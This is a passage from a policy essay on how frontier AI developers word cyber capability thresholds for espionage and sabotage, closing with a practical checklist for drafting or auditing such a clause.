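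Goemans and colleagues recognise the general problem. Their template requires a separate claim that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable together, and they expect developers to support it with outside assessments. An access-first threshold catches Model B at the first step. A drafter who prefers two thresholds could add a rule that a model close to both counts as having crossed one. The drafter could also set a warning level below each threshold, similar to the Tracked Capability Level, the lower tier in Google's framework.

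A separate threshold for espionage could also make spying seem tolerable. Company staff may treat everything below the 40% threshold as permitted, particularly if the threshold for damage is stricter. A single threshold avoids this. So does the access-first approach, because a spy's break-in triggers the same basic safeguards as a saboteur's. A target list makes the problem worse for every ministry and company not on it. A drafter who still wants two thresholds can reduce the risk by basing the espionage threshold on the total thefts a model could support in a year, as the last example did, instead of on the harm from one theft.

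The main complaint about a single broad threshold is that it restricts defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse. Such mistakes can slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but the task stops for customers who connect their own software to the model.

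This is a real drawback, but splitting the threshold would do little to reduce it, because defenders mostly need the abilities that spies and saboteurs share. A wide threshold can also have narrow safeguards, such as the separate access that OpenAI gives trusted defenders. A target list would not restrict most security consultants, but it would restrict the people who protect power and water systems, so it would need to exempt them from the start.

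The access-first design addresses more of these objections than the others do, and a drafter can include the listed targets in its damage scenarios. It suits a developer that can test what happens after a break-in. A developer that cannot would be more honest to set a single threshold, because its tests would not support the distinctions in the other clauses.

### A checklist for drafting or auditing a clause

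1. List the harms the clause covers. State where ransomware, theft of money and preparation for attack belong, since none of them fits neatly under espionage or destructive effects.
2. Check the examples against the definition. A hard-to-detect intrusion is not an example of a destructive attack.
3. If the clause uses the word "sabotage", specify whether people or an AI system commits it.
4. Name the attackers, including expert teams and states if they count, and say whether the clause covers help to people or only attacks that a model carries out alone. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to define which intentions they are considering as well.
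5. Give the baseline for uplift a date, and use the same date for espionage and damage.
6. Connect the ability to a level of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises OpenAI for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm. For espionage, say whether losses from many thefts add up.
7. Describe the test, including the starting point, the number of runs and whether safeguards are off. State whether success means access, collection or damage.
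8. Give the clause and the same results to two evaluators who have not discussed them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators would reach the same decision.
9. Decide in advance what happens if the result is too uncertain to place the model above or below the line, or if the model is just under two lines.
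10. Include a test for a model that cannot break in but could help someone who already has access to industrial equipment.
11. Write down what the developer will do differently when a model crosses each line. If the answers are the same, merge the thresholds.
12. Say how defenders get access, and whether any exemption for government intelligence work covers breaking into systems.
13. Check that the text is still current, and look for companion documents.
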